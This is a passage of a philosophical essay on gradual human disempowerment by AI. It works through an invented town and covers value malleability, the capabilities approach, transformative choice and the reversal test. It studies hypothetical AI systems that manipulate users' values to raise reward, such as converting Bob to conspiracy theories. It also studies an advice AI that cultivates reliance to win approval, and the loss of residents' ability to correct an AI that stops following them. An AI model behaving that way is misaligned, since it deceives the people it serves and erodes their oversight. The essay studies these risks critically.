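In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. For Ammann, whether a change is legitimate depends on how it came about, not on whether the new values are good. The criteria are how far the person directed the process and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it.

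Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. A man suspects he is missing something in the music and keeps going to concerts until he hears it. A woman joins a jazz-worshipping cult, which uses drugs and psychological pressure to convert her. A third person watches whatever a recommendation system offers and becomes obsessed with jazz. Ammann counts the first change as legitimate and the second as illegitimate, and thinks the third has features of both, much like the baker's.

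A system that met this standard would have to let people see that their values were changing and make it easy to stop. It also could not lock them into their existing values. An assistant that suggested hobbies based only on a fixed profile of someone's tastes might keep her from discovering a new one.

The standard is vague about how much self-direction is enough, and Ammann says it still needs testing on parenting and education. People also sometimes have good reason to give up the power to stop, as when someone enters a clinic that won't let him leave for a month. And a person may be able to change course but no longer want to, like the baker, who could delete his app today.

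Franklin and colleagues would take account of people's preferences about how their preferences change. For example, a resident might tell her assistant in advance that it may change her mind with arguments but not by repetition. This approach respects differences between people, but her views about acceptable influence could also drift. Even the idea that people should judge calmly and with full information is a preference about how preferences should form, and some people think their true preferences emerge in emotional moments.

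A system also needs to represent the difference between reconsidering a value and drifting away from it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a ranking of options can't do this because it doesn't include a person's reasons for the ranking, so the librarian's and the baker's would look identical. The paper, which Duvenaud co-wrote, calls for models that include people's reasons, but describes such work as still mostly theoretical.

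The most detailed proposal is Kanwal and Tran's constructive alignment, which would let a system try to improve a person's well-being only within five constraints. Each constraint has a gap that matters in the town.

| Constraint | What the system must do | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limit conflict between a person's urges, goals, commitments and values | It could end a conflict by weakening her wish to govern herself |
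| Reflective endorsement | Produce a course of events that she doesn't regret at the end | It may have shaped the values she judges by |
| Bounded influence | Limit how far and how fast it shifts her preferences | Someone has to say what they would otherwise have been |
| Epistemic integrity | Avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate | True but one-sided clips might pass |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants | Contented, predictable people might get the least protection |

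Bounded influence comes closest to a measurable rule. At each time *t*, it compares the preferences a person is expected to have under the system's policy with those she would be expected to have under a baseline policy. The distance between them, Δ(*t*), must stay below a limit δ, and the sum of the distances over time must stay within a budget *B*:

Δ(*t*) ≤ δ for every *t*, and Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*

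Suppose the baker's wish for a say in the budget would have stayed at 60 out of 100 without the app, but with it falls by 1 point a month for 24 months. The gap between the two levels reaches 24 points, and the monthly gaps add up to 300. If the rule had set a limit of 200 on this total, it would have stopped the app in month 20, when the total reached 210, although no single month's change was large. The rule can therefore catch gradual influence that Mele's conditions miss.

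Kanwal and Tran intend the limit δ to control the speed of change, but as written it controls only the size of the gap. A limit of 25 would allow a 24-point change overnight. To limit speed, the rule would have to compare each month's gap with the previous month's.

Kanwal and Tran don't specify how large either limit should be, how to measure distance or which baseline to use. The baker's baseline could be no app, a less addictive app or a local newspaper, and each would give a different figure. For education, they suggest comparing an AI with a human tutor. A similar comparison for the student would require knowing how human parents would have raised her, and parents differ widely in how much they let their children decide.

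## Judging loss by what people are able to do

Telling whether the student's contentment is really her own requires knowing how she would have turned out without the AI. Another way to judge her situation is to look at what she is able to do, regardless of what she wants. Amartya Sen proposed this standard, the capabilities approach, partly because people who have little often stop wanting more, and Martha Nussbaum later made it more specific.

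### Fasting and starving

A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being well fed or sitting on a council. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. A person's capability set contains every combination of functionings open to her, and she lives out one of them. The combinations matter because some options exclude others. A woman who could take a job or look after her father, but not both, has a smaller set than a woman who could do both.

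In *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), Sen compares Gandhi, who fasted in protest against British rule, with the victim of a famine. Both went hungry, so they were alike in that functioning. But their capability sets differed, because Gandhi could have eaten and the victim could not. A record of what each person ate would not show this difference.

Suppose that only 30 per cent of residents in the invented town used to vote in council elections. When the council loses its powers, the other 70 per cent live exactly as before. Standard consumer theory values a set of options only by the one a person picks, as Sen (1987) points out in *Freedom of Choice*, so it would count this as no loss to them. Sen thinks this confuses how well off people are with how free they are. The non-voters may or may not be worse off, but they are clearly less free, because they can no longer change their minds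 and vote.

Rights and possessions are only a rough guide to capability. Two people may own identical bicycles, but if one is disabled, they can't get around equally well. Sen calls the things that make this difference conversion factors, and *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) sorts them into personal ones such as health and literacy, social ones such as law and custom, and environmental ones such as distance. In the town, a retired accountant might use her AI assistant to find a mistake in the budget, while her neighbour, with the same assistant, wouldn't know what to ask.

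Simply counting options would be a bad way to measure a capability set. The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved in 1990 that anyone who accepts three simple conditions has to rank sets by the number of options alone. One condition is that all sets with a single option offer equal freedom, so someone who can only starve is as free as someone who can only eat well. By this measure, a resident who lost her vote and gained 500 films would be much freer. Sen had already argued that people can't avoid judging how much each capability matters.

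### Well-being and agency

Sen's 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, treat well-being and agency as separate ways of looking at a person. Agency is the ability to pursue goals that a person values and has reason to value, whether or not those goals benefit her. Alkire's *Concepts and Measures of Agency* (2008) gives the example of a volunteer who works late at a homeless shelter. The work increases her agency but lowers her well-being, because she ends up tired and anxious.

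The town's AI could easily improve a resident's life while reducing her influence over what the town does. She might want the town to take in more refugees, even if that means higher taxes and a longer wait for the doctor. In year 40 she may be healthier and have more free time than in year 0, but be less able to make this happen.

### Nussbaum's list

In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) argues that a society is fully just only if it guarantees every citizen ten capabilities, each up to some threshold. They are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment.

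Practical reason is the ability to form an idea of a good life and to think critically about how to plan one's own. The student, who has never decided much for herself, may have very little of it. But relying on AI doesn't have to weaken it. A woman who asks an AI which job to take keeps the capability if she could think the question through and reject the answer. She may even strengthen it if she learns from the AI about jobs she had never heard of.

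Control over one's environment has a political and a material side. The political side is being able to take part *effectively* in the political choices that govern one's life. Nussbaum notes that many women have the vote on paper but face violence if they leave the house, so they lack the capability. Residents who choose between two budgets that the AI picked can vote safely, but their votes don't achieve much. The material side includes owning property, seeking work on equal terms and being able to use practical reason at work. An official who spends her days signing off the AI's decisions keeps her salary but loses most of her ability to use practical reason at work.

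Nobody has to use these capabilities. The Amish believe it is wrong to take part in politics, but they support other people's right to vote, and Nussbaum would not require the Amish to take part.

Nussbaum also doesn't think an entitlement depends on how much people mind losing it. Motorcyclists might pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little to keep the vote, yet only the vote is on her list. Her approach can therefore be used to identify a loss even among contented residents. But it assumes an idea of what a life worthy of human dignity requires. Someone who thinks people can live with dignity under a well-run administration they don't control will dispute the last item on her list, control over one's environment.

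### Gains in health, losses in control

The table gives invented scores out of 100 for what a typical resident is able to do, however she feels about it.

| Capability | Year 0 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily health | 60 | 85 |
| Play and leisure | 50 | 80 |
| Practical reason | 70 | 60 |
| Political control | 75 | 15 |

A modest disagreement about weights is enough to reverse the conclusion about the town. With equal weights, the average falls from about 64 to 60, so the town has become slightly worse. If health counts double, the average rises from 63 to 65, so the town has improved.

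Nussbaum would not let the gains in health make up for the loss of control. If the threshold for each capability is 40, the town met all four in year 0 and fails one in year 40. Raising health and leisure to 100 wouldn't change this, because she thinks a society that neglects one capability to promote the others has shortchanged its citizens. She does allow a society to prioritize some capabilities temporarily. If health had started at 35, the town would have failed a threshold in year 0 as well, and it might have had good reason to delegate for a few years, provided it could still take back control.

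Thresholds have their own problems. With a threshold of 40, a fall in political control from 75 to 41 does not count as an injustice, but a further fall to 39 does. Someone also has to choose the threshold, and the town would pass if it were set at 10. Failing also doesn't distinguish the town from other places, since Nussbaum (2014) accepts that no nation fully meets her list.

Sen prefers to leave the weights to public discussion, because they should depend on circumstances. Food should come before shelter when people are dying of hunger, but shelter may come first if they are well fed and homeless. He rejects any fixed ranking in which the smallest gain in one capability outweighs a large change in another. On his view, residents could reasonably decide that better health was worth some loss of control.

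But people need some political capability to make that decision and to revisit it later. If they traded away so much that they could no longer debate the weights or act on the result, they would lose the procedure that justified the trade. Sen's position therefore seems to require at least one minimum of its own, for political capability. This minimum could be low, since people can reconsider the whole arrangement without running the buses themselves.

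### An AI that always does what residents want

Losing political control may seem unimportant if the AI does whatever residents want anyway. Sen distinguishes two senses of having power over a decision. People have effective power if the outcome is what they would choose and happens because they would choose it, and procedural control if they do the choosing themselves.

In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit (2001) recounts Sen's example of an unconscious patient whose doctors withhold a treatment she would have refused, although they think it would help her. Her wishes determine what happens even though she isn't choosing anything. Similarly, police who prevent muggings serve the liberty of people who don't want to be mugged.

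A benevolent AI would give residents effective power without procedural control, and for many decisions this is all they should want. Few people would enjoy drawing up a bus timetable, for example. The philosopher G. A. Cohen accused Sen of an "athletic" picture of life, in which people live well only by actively choosing everything. Pettit replies that Sen wants people's preferences to determine what happens, which doesn't require them to be constantly active.

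Effective power requires more than getting what you want. The AI would also have to act differently if residents wanted something different, including to run the town themselves. In year 40 it can't grant that wish, because no resident knows how anymore. Residents therefore lack effective power over who decides, and they may never discover this, because they don't ask to take over.

A better AI might have kept training people and been ready to hand everything back within a month. If it were also certain to stay reliable, residents would lose much less, but they would still lose something.

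Sen imagines a woman called Natasha who has decided to go out for the evening. If the authorities order her to go out, she does just what she would have done, but they have still violated her freedom. Sen calls this the process aspect of freedom and says that capabilities can't adequately account for it. If the authorities make her stay in and polish other people's shoes, they also take away her opportunity to do what she wants. If somebody imposed an AI on residents, it would be ordering them about even if it did exactly what they liked, unlike an AI that they had asked to take over and could dismiss.

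A town also doesn't always have a single set of wishes for an AI to follow. Say it can afford only one of three projects, and residents fall into three equal groups with these rankings:

- clinic, buses, park
- buses, park, clinic
- park, clinic, buses

Two-thirds of residents prefer the clinic to the buses, two-thirds prefer the buses to the park, and two-thirds prefer the park to the clinic. Whatever the AI funds, most residents would have preferred something else. Sen thinks a group's effective power may depend on what all or nearly all of its members would have chosen, but no option here has that much support. The result depends on the procedure for choosing, so if the AI picks the procedure, it is making the decision and not just carrying it out. Residents could avoid this by agreeing on a voting rule for the AI to apply, but they would then need control over the rule.

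People also often work out what they want by arguing about it. Sen thinks taking part in politics helps create values as well as express them. If residents stopped debating budgets, the AI could still predict what they would say, but it would have less and less considered opinion to base its predictions on.

If the AI were perfectly reliable and residents could dismiss it, these losses would seem real but modest. They would matter most to people like the former councillor who loved budget debates, and for everyone else, better health care could well outweigh them.

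The loss is much bigger if the AI might not stay reliable. Pettit's objection to the kind master also applies to capability. Pettit argues that if an oil-rich ruler pays for excellent food, schools and hospitals, perhaps on a whim, his subjects still don't have the capability to be healthy or educated, however likely the ruler is to keep paying. Cohen, by contrast, held that a person has access to anything she actually has, however she got it.

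The town's case doesn't depend on who is right about the word "capability". Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the AI, or the supplier behind it, stops following residents' wishes. Over 40 years, the chance of at least one failure is about 33 per cent. If residents can correct a failure within a year, they should expect about 0.4 bad years out of 40. If they can't, and the first failure lasts for the rest of the period, they should expect about 7. If the yearly chance of failure were 0.1 per cent, the figures would be about 0.04 and 0.8, so losing the ability to correct failures would still multiply the expected number of bad years by about 20.

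Pettit's account also suggests how residents could be secure without making every decision. A democratic government has to respect people's preferences partly because it fears their reaction, activists speak up for them, and its members live under their own laws. A town could require the supplier to pay for bad outcomes and keep a rival supplier ready to take over. These safeguards work only if somebody can still recognise a bad outcome and act on it.

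### Who writes the list, and whether it can drift

Sen accepts lists made for particular purposes, and he helped choose the few indicators in the United Nations' Human Development Index. He objects to a single final list that theorists write without public discussion. Any capability left off such a list gets a weight of zero in every case, whatever people later come to understand.

Nussbaum answers that without a list the approach is too vague to criticise anything. Freedoms conflict, as when rich donors' freedom to fund campaigns reduces the worth of other people's votes, so someone has to say which ones matter. She aims to persuade people of her list, not impose it, and leaves the details to each country's citizens, legislatures and courts. She adds that an argument for girls' education can be sound long before most people accept it. She argues convincingly that the approach needs some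 specific content, but she doesn't show that her ten items are the right ones.

Critics may also suspect that a list with voting, property and employment on it describes a modern Western democracy. Nussbaum keeps the items general partly to address this, so Germany and the United States can both protect free speech while drawing its limits differently. Sen points to older and non-Western examples, such as Nelson Mandela's recollection of meetings at the regent's house in Mqhekezweni, where both chiefs and labourers could speak. A few examples can't prove that everyone values a say, but they are evidence against the idea that only Westerners do. It is harder to answer the objection that employment belongs on the list only in the modern era. If AI did nearly all the work, an equal right to seek a job might be worth little, and people would have to ask what jobs had given them.

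Lists of capabilities should sometimes change. Sen thinks it was reasonable for India not to worry much about nationwide communication in 1947, but that internet access later became an important capability. Nussbaum also expects to revise her list and accepts that items may be removed.

This openness lets the standard shift as baselines do. By year 40, residents might think of political control as people now think of knighthood, and drop it from the list. With the same scores, the average in the table then rises from 60 to 75 across the three remaining capabilities, instead of falling slightly as it did when political control was included.

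Sen's safeguard is to include views from a distance, an idea he takes from Adam Smith, who thought people can judge their own sentiments only by trying to see them as others would. Residents could consult people in towns that still govern themselves and read the reasons earlier residents gave for wanting a council. They could also publish results under both the old list and the new one, and require an argument for each deletion. These steps would expose the drift without settling whose list is right, and they would help less if every town had changed in the same way at the same time.

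### Carrying the approach over to AI

Much of the early work on AI and capabilities concerned access. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) describes a 2019 United Nations roadmap that would judge AI systems by how well they fit existing development goals and human rights, with a focus on low- and middle-income countries. This approach makes sense where people lack doctors and teachers, since AI could give them capabilities they have never had. Gradual disempowerment is a different problem because it could happen even to people who have all the AI they want.

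*HEARSAYBENCH* tests whether AI systems can work out how abstract rights apply to people's lives. It draws on human rights reports because people rarely write down the constraints they deal with every day. An assistant might tell a woman to register to vote without realising that her husband keeps her identity papers. An AI that ran a town by what residents said they wanted could make a similar mistake, since people seldom mention options they have never had.

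The most ambitious proposal is Keyun Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, which addresses an economy where artificial general intelligence does much of the valuable thinking. Ruan defines a system's value as how much it changes people's lasting capability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it, taking into account who gains and who loses. That value includes people's ability to refuse, to leave and to revise their aims.

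To handle trade-offs, Ruan combines something like Nussbaum's thresholds with something like Sen's public weighing. People may weigh gains against losses above agreed floors, but more convenient entertainment can't automatically make up for the destruction of a community's health or autonomy. Ruan would also publish separate results for each dimension, so that readers could see a collapse in one of them even when the average was good. They would see the town's 15 for political control, for example, whatever its scores for health.

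Ruan deliberately leaves formulas and measurements for later work, so the theory doesn't yet specify how high any floor should be. It starts from physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. It addresses political influence separately, by requiring that people be able to contest decisions and help govern the systems that affect them.

Those requirements matter because refusing and leaving are mostly individual acts. A resident in year 40 could turn down the AI's advice on her diet, her job and her marriage and still have no effect on the budget. She could move to another town, but she would have no more influence there if an AI ran it in the same way.

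## Whether the people before or after a change should judge it

Capability scores can show that people in the invented town became healthier and lost control, but somebody still has to decide whether the gain matters more than the loss. Asking the residents doesn't answer that question, because their values changed along with the town.

A simpler version uses two scores, influence and comfort. In state A, the town in year 0, influence is 100 and comfort is 50. In state B, the town in year 40, influence is 20 and comfort is 90. The earlier standpoint is that of people before the change, who give influence a weight of 0.6 and comfort 0.4. The later standpoint is that of people living after the change, whose values were partly formed by it. They give influence a weight of only 0.1 and comfort 0.9.

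| Who judges | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier standpoint | 80 | 48 |
| Later standpoint | 55 | 83 |

Each generation prefers its own town, and neither is mistaken about the facts. A visitor wouldn't be neutral either, because she would need her own weights to compare the two. Anyone who gives influence more than a third of the weight prefers A, and anyone who gives it less prefers B. Giving it exactly a third makes the two tie, but that weight is also a judgment about what influence is worth.

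### Decisions that change the person deciding

In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that the usual theory of rational choice doesn't cover some very big decisions. These decisions, such as whether to defect from the Eastern bloc, can't be reversed and change a person's basic beliefs and desires. Under that theory, a choice is rational if it best satisfies her desires, given her beliefs. But the decision changes both, so it also changes the basis for judging what is rational.

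Her later version, *Big Decisions* (2006), mentions a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends who had them. He had a child, became boring and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit answers the question of whether he chose rightly with more questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

L. A. Paul made the problem famous in 2014. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that Paul is concerned with experiences that both teach people what something is like, which they couldn't have learned otherwise, and change their core preferences. Her main example is becoming a parent. Some critics doubt that people are so ignorant beforehand, since someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling already knows a good deal about parenthood. Residents in year 0 could similarly visit a town that had already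 delegated its decisions, but however much they learned, they would still judge the town by their own weights.

Ruth Chang argues in *Transformative Choices* that the cases Paul and Ullmann-Margalit describe raise no difficulty for standard theories of rational choice. If she is right, people in year 0 can rationally act on the values they have. But this wouldn't show that people in year 40, whose values are just as coherent, are wrong about their own town.

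The town may never face a big decision. Ullmann-Margalit uses the term "drifting" for making a series of small decisions and seeing only in retrospect how much they shaped one's life. For example, coffee with a new acquaintance can lead to decades together that transform both people. Residents' values could change in the same way if the town hands AI the bus timetables and later the school places, without anyone ever comparing A with B. Ji (2026) adds in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI can make drifting feel like choosing, for example when a system's ranking of careers makes one future seem like a person's own idea.

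Ullmann-Margalit also recommends approaching a big decision through small, reversible steps. A couple can live together before they marry, and a professor can teach abroad for a term before moving there. A one-year trial would be sensible for the town too. But a trial long enough to show residents what delegation is like may also begin to change their priorities, so they may judge it differently than they would have when they ordered it.

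### Why being glad afterwards can be a bad reason

A supporter of delegation in year 0 might argue that everyone will be glad of it afterwards. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, explains why this can be a bad argument even if the prediction is true and the later gladness is reasonable. A 14-year-old who has a baby will probably love the child and be glad she had it. She should still have waited, because her life would have gone much better if she had. Her later gladness is reasonable because she loves that particular child, a reason she does not have before she conceives.

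If she waits, she will love the child she has in her twenties and be glad she waited. The town's residents will likewise be content with either choice. They will rate A at 80 if the town keeps its council and its values, and B at 83 if it delegates and their values change.

The extra 3 points are a poor tiebreaker. Harman imagines a woman called Mary who is barely coping with four children and knows that a fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off. If she had the fifth, she would be more intensely glad of her choice than if she had decided against it, because love stirs stronger feelings than prudence, but that wouldn't make the choice wise.

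Harman still thinks later gladness is often good evidence. Someone who stays in to finish a paper is glad the next day because staying in was the better choice. Her gladness would be much weaker evidence if it came from misleading information, from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person she would otherwise have been. In the town, a resident who is glad because she can now see a doctor the same day gives a reason that people in year 0 would recognise, since they valued comfort too. But a resident who is glad because she can't imagine being the sort of person who goes to council meetings gives them very little evidence that the change was good.

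R. Jay Wallace examines a similar case in *The View from Here* (2013). On his account, a mother who loves her child unconditionally is committed to affirming whatever was necessary for the child to exist. She can't wish, all things considered, that she had waited, although she can still think her decision was unjustified. Wallace extends this to people whose comfortable lives depend on social injustice. If they affirm their lives, they are committed to affirming conditions they ought to regret, which he finds disturbing.

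A resident born in year 20 could be in that position. Her marriage and closest friendships might never have happened without the AI contract, so by affirming them she would affirm the contract too. One can doubt this step, because people seem able to treasure a friendship that began in a war without being glad, on balance, that the war happened. But even if Wallace is right, the resident's affirmation doesn't show that the town was justified in signing the contract.

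### A weighted average of selves

If neither standpoint should decide alone, the two could be combined. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves, and weights each self's values. One of his examples resembles the town. Aneri has job offers from the police and from a conservation service. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, but conservation offers enough self-direction to suit her well, while she would now find police work frustrating. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. If she joined the police, the work would suit her later values very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones.

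For the town, let *w* be the weight on the later standpoint and 1 − *w* the weight on the earlier one. The combined scores are then

A: 80(1 − *w*) + 55*w* = 80 − 25*w*

B: 48(1 − *w*) + 83*w* = 48 + 35*w*

With equal weights, A wins by 67.5 to 65.5. The scores are equal when *w* is 32/60, or about 0.53, and B wins when *w* is higher. Two people who agree on every fact about the town and on what each generation values could still reach opposite conclusions if one sets *w* at 0.5 and the other at 0.6.

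Simple rules for choosing the weights can give odd results. Suppose every year's residents count equally, and the weight they give influence falls steadily from 0.6 in year 0 to 0.1 in year 40, then stays there. The average weight over years 0 to 40 is 0.35, just over a third, so A wins. If the average also includes years 41 to 43, it falls below a third and B wins, though nothing in the town has changed since year 40.

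The method also requires a point to mean the same to both generations. A wins under equal weights only because the earlier generation prefers it by 32 points, while the later one prefers B by 28. Pettigrew considers a rule that rescales each self's values so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. If A and B are the only outcomes, they then tie under equal weights.

### Ancestors' wishes and descendants' existence

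By year 80, nearly everyone who voted on the contract will be dead. Many philosophers think past values shouldn't count even within one life. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for a man to base a decision for himself partly on what he had wanted ten years earlier.

Pettigrew disagrees, using the example of Roshni, who is leaning slightly against going to university. Her late grandmother wanted her to go, and had given up painting and country walks to teach her. It seems reasonable for Roshni to let this tip the balance. Pettigrew goes further and argues that people who have justly benefited from certain sacrifices are obliged to give some weight to the preferences of those who made them.

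On this principle, residents in year 80 might owe something to people who spent their evenings on committees to build the town's hospital and wanted their descendants to govern themselves. Robert Nozick objected to such principles on the grounds that nobody can thrust a book on you and then demand payment. Pettigrew replies that people have many obligations they never agreed to, such as helping a drowning child. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because everyone should want to save the child anyway, whereas Roshni needn't share her grandmother's wishes. The principle could also favour B, if earlier residents made sacrifices so that their grandchildren could live in comfort.

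Derek Parfit's non-identity problem complicates descendants' own judgment. Small changes in people's lives affect whom they meet and when they conceive, and a different moment of conception means a different child. After a few generations, probably none of the town's residents would have existed if the council had kept its powers. As long as their lives are worth living, they can't say that the council's decision left them worse off.

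This weakens their approval as well as their complaints, because someone who is glad to be alive has a reason to be glad of the contract whether or not the town is well run. Parfit still thought such decisions could be criticized. If the same number of people would live either way, he thought it would be worse if those who lived were worse off than the others would have been. But which residents are worse off depends on the standpoint we judge from, so we can't use his principle to choose between the two standpoints.

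The non-identity problem also doesn't rule out complaints about later decisions. A 20-year-old in year 40 may exist only because of the contract, but she will exist whether or not the town restores the council in year 41. If it doesn't, she can say the decision makes her worse off.

### Which values an AI should serve

AI researchers make a similar choice when they decide what a system should pursue. Developers usually train a system on one fixed reward function, a rule that scores its actions by how well they match people's preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally model a reward function that changes with the user's state of mind, which the system can influence. They ask which version of the function the system should serve.

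In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Each exposure is worth −100 by his original values and +100 once he has changed. If the system counts Bob's opinion at each moment, it loses 100 points on the first exposure and gains 100 on every later one, so converting him gives a positive total from the third step. Serving only his initial values would prevent this. But if Bob already believed in conspiracies when the system first learned his values, the same rule would keep him believing in them.

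Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can also describe influence that seems desirable. Suppose the AI gave Bob difficult novels, which he disliked at first and came to love. The numbers could be identical, so we can't tell from them whose values should count. The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system may have to do nothing.

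In August 2026, Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, avoided part of this problem by fixing the standard in advance. The paper models an AI that can only give advice. A fraction ε of the user's behaviour follows the advice, and the AI's own messages can make that fraction grow. The user's loss at time *t* is

Loss(*t*) = what she could have attained alone at the start − what she can expect to attain from time *t*

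Both terms use her initial values. In the smallest example, she can do a hard task that she values at 1 or an easy one that she values at 0, and the AI steers her towards the easy one. The AI earns her approval, and can give up a little of it now to make her more reliant and more approving later. With Oberman's numbers, the AI's best strategy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but does in sessions of 16. If the relationship never ended and reliance never faded, the AI would build it until ε reached about 0.47. She could then guarantee herself only about 53 per cent of what she could have attained alone.

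The index can record this loss even while her approval rises, which makes it more useful than a satisfaction rating. But if she also comes to prefer the easy task, she may have lost nothing by her new values. Oberman leaves such changes in values to future work, so the index doesn't establish that her initial values are the right ones to use.

### Five answers

Most proposals about who should judge fit one of five answers, each of which roughly corresponds to an objective that Carroll and colleagues compare.

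| Who judges | Verdict on the town | Nearest AI objective |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier standpoint | A | Serve the person's initial values |
| Later standpoint | B | Serve the person's final values |
| Both must agree | Keep whichever state already exists | Act only if every set of values prefers it to inaction |
| Weighted average | A, unless the later standpoint gets more than about 0.53 of the weight | Weight values by how likely the person would be to hold them without the AI |
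| Idealised reflection | Depends on where reflection leads | Serve one privileged set of values |

If a change is judged by the views people held before it, nobody can win a more favorable judgment by changing their minds. The best objection is that this preserves old mistakes. In 1850, people in many towns would have counted votes for women as a loss. It can also make people miserable for the sake of wishes they no longer have. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he became one. An AI that acted on his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there.

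People judging after a change know what the new life is like and have to live it. But anyone with the power to change their values could manufacture their approval. The same problem affects a well-known test for nudges, which is whether people would be better off as judged by themselves. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) describes Paul and Sunstein's worry that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. Ignoring values that changed illegitimately would help, but the criteria for legitimate change are still vague.

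Requiring a change to be an improvement from both standpoints rules out changes that are a loss from either, but it also favours whatever already exists. Suppose a state C has influence at 90 and comfort at 70. C scores higher than A from both the earlier standpoint (82 to 80) and the later one (72 to 55), so a town in state A could move to C. A town already in state B could not, because B scores higher than C from the later standpoint (83 to 72). The rule would therefore be a good safeguard before the town delegates, but 40 years later it would protect the result of the drift.

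A weighted average counts everyone's values, but someone has to choose the weights. Using the values people would probably have had without the AI is less arbitrary than averaging. If residents' weight on influence would have fallen to 0.5 anyway, those values would favour A by 75 to 55. But nobody can observe what residents would have valued, and their values might not have been better without the AI.

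Idealised reflection means judging a change by what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Roderick Firth proposed an ideal observer in 1952, and in 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would act on what humanity would want under better conditions. Reflection could at least separate real changes of value from temptation. Pettigrew contrasts Bill, a lifelong atheist who wants a priest only when he is terrified on his deathbed, with Brenda, who found God before the accident that killed her. He thinks Bill still holds his old values and Brenda doesn't. A resident who defers to the AI only when she is exhausted may, like Bill, still hold her old values.

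The best objection is that someone must decide what counts as better conditions, and people who start with different values may not end up agreeing. Suppose reflection lowered the earlier generation's weight on influence from 0.6 to 0.45 and raised the later generation's from 0.1 to 0.3. Their weights would be much closer, but the earlier generation would still prefer A, by 72.5 to 58.5, and the later generation would still prefer B, by 69 to 65. Reflection would settle the matter only if both weights ended up above one third, where A scores higher, or both below it, where B does. That might depend on where people did their reflecting, such as in a council chamber or on holiday.

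## Tests for whether people would keep the control they have lost

Reflection might never bring the two generations to agree, but researchers could still test what residents say in year 40 more directly. They could check whether the residents' contentment with an influence of 20 fits their other judgments, or offer the residents their influence back and see whether they take it.

### The reversal test

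In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) devised a check for status quo bias while defending the genetic enhancement of intelligence. Many people think making everyone cleverer would do more harm than good. Most of them would presumably also say making everyone less clever would be bad, so they must believe the present level of human intelligence is better than any level close to it. That could be true, but a quantity that could take many values is unlikely to be at the best one by luck, so Bostrom and Ord ask these people to explain why the present level is best. If they can't, they probably favour it only because it is the present one.

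In the town's version of the test, residents in year 40 say first whether their influence should fall from 20 to 0, and then whether it should rise to 40. They pass if they welcome either change, but if they reject both, they must explain why 20 is best.

Judging by the influence and comfort scores, such a reason may be hard to find. Over 40 years the town lost 80 points of influence and gained 40 of comfort, or half a point of comfort for each point of influence. If that rate held throughout, residents who give influence a weight of only 0.1 would rate the town at 90 with no influence, 83 with 20 points and 76 with 40. By their own values, they should want to give up the rest. They would have a good reason not to if the last 20 points include a power they care about, or if handing over the last few decisions would bring little extra comfort.

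People who defended an influence index of 100 in year 0 face the same two questions. Residents could have had more influence than that, for example by voting on each road scheme. At the same rate, raising influence to 120 would have cut comfort to 40, and by the earlier generation's weights the town's score would have risen from 80 to 88. A resident who opposed the AI contract but wanted no extra meetings has to explain why 100 was the right level.

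Bostrom and Ord consider several answers. One is that evolution may already have found the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart. A defender of the council could similarly say that generations of trial and error had settled its powers, though arrangements can survive without being good for people. Another answer is that changing would be difficult. Residents in year 40 can truthfully say that nobody knows how to run the town and that learning would take years. This may justify staying at 20 even if 20 isn't a good level in itself.

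The argument from risk works better for those who defended 100. A town that took on too many meetings could drop them the following year, but it might never regain influence it gave to the AI. Bostrom and Ord would add that a change's unknown benefits count as well as its unknown dangers, so the defenders still have to argue that the expected losses are larger.

The test is also less decisive for big changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best level. Asking residents about 18 and 22 would therefore be a stronger test than asking about 0 and 40. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked one way of answering their challenge, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

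### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord tell a longer story to deal with the costs of change. A chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. People take a safe gene therapy that permanently raises their intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Many years later the chemical is about to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer unless they act to stop it. It would be absurd to put poison back in the water. But people who leave things alone will end up as clever as if they had taken the therapy and there had never been any poison. They therefore have a strong reason to favour the therapy even where there is no poison.

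Suppose residents in year 40 want to keep their influence at 20 points, but a new national law is about to take all 20 away. They could make up for the loss by training a panel of residents to check the AI's budgets. If they would do that, suppose parliament then repeals the law ten years later. Their influence will rise to 40 unless the town disbands the panel. Residents who would keep the panel have a reason to train one today, even without the law.

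The argument is weaker if training is expensive. The town has already paid for it by the time of the repeal, so residents could sensibly keep the panel and still think that going from 20 to 40 wouldn't have been worth the price. Bostrom and Ord avoid this problem by assuming that the therapy is affordable.

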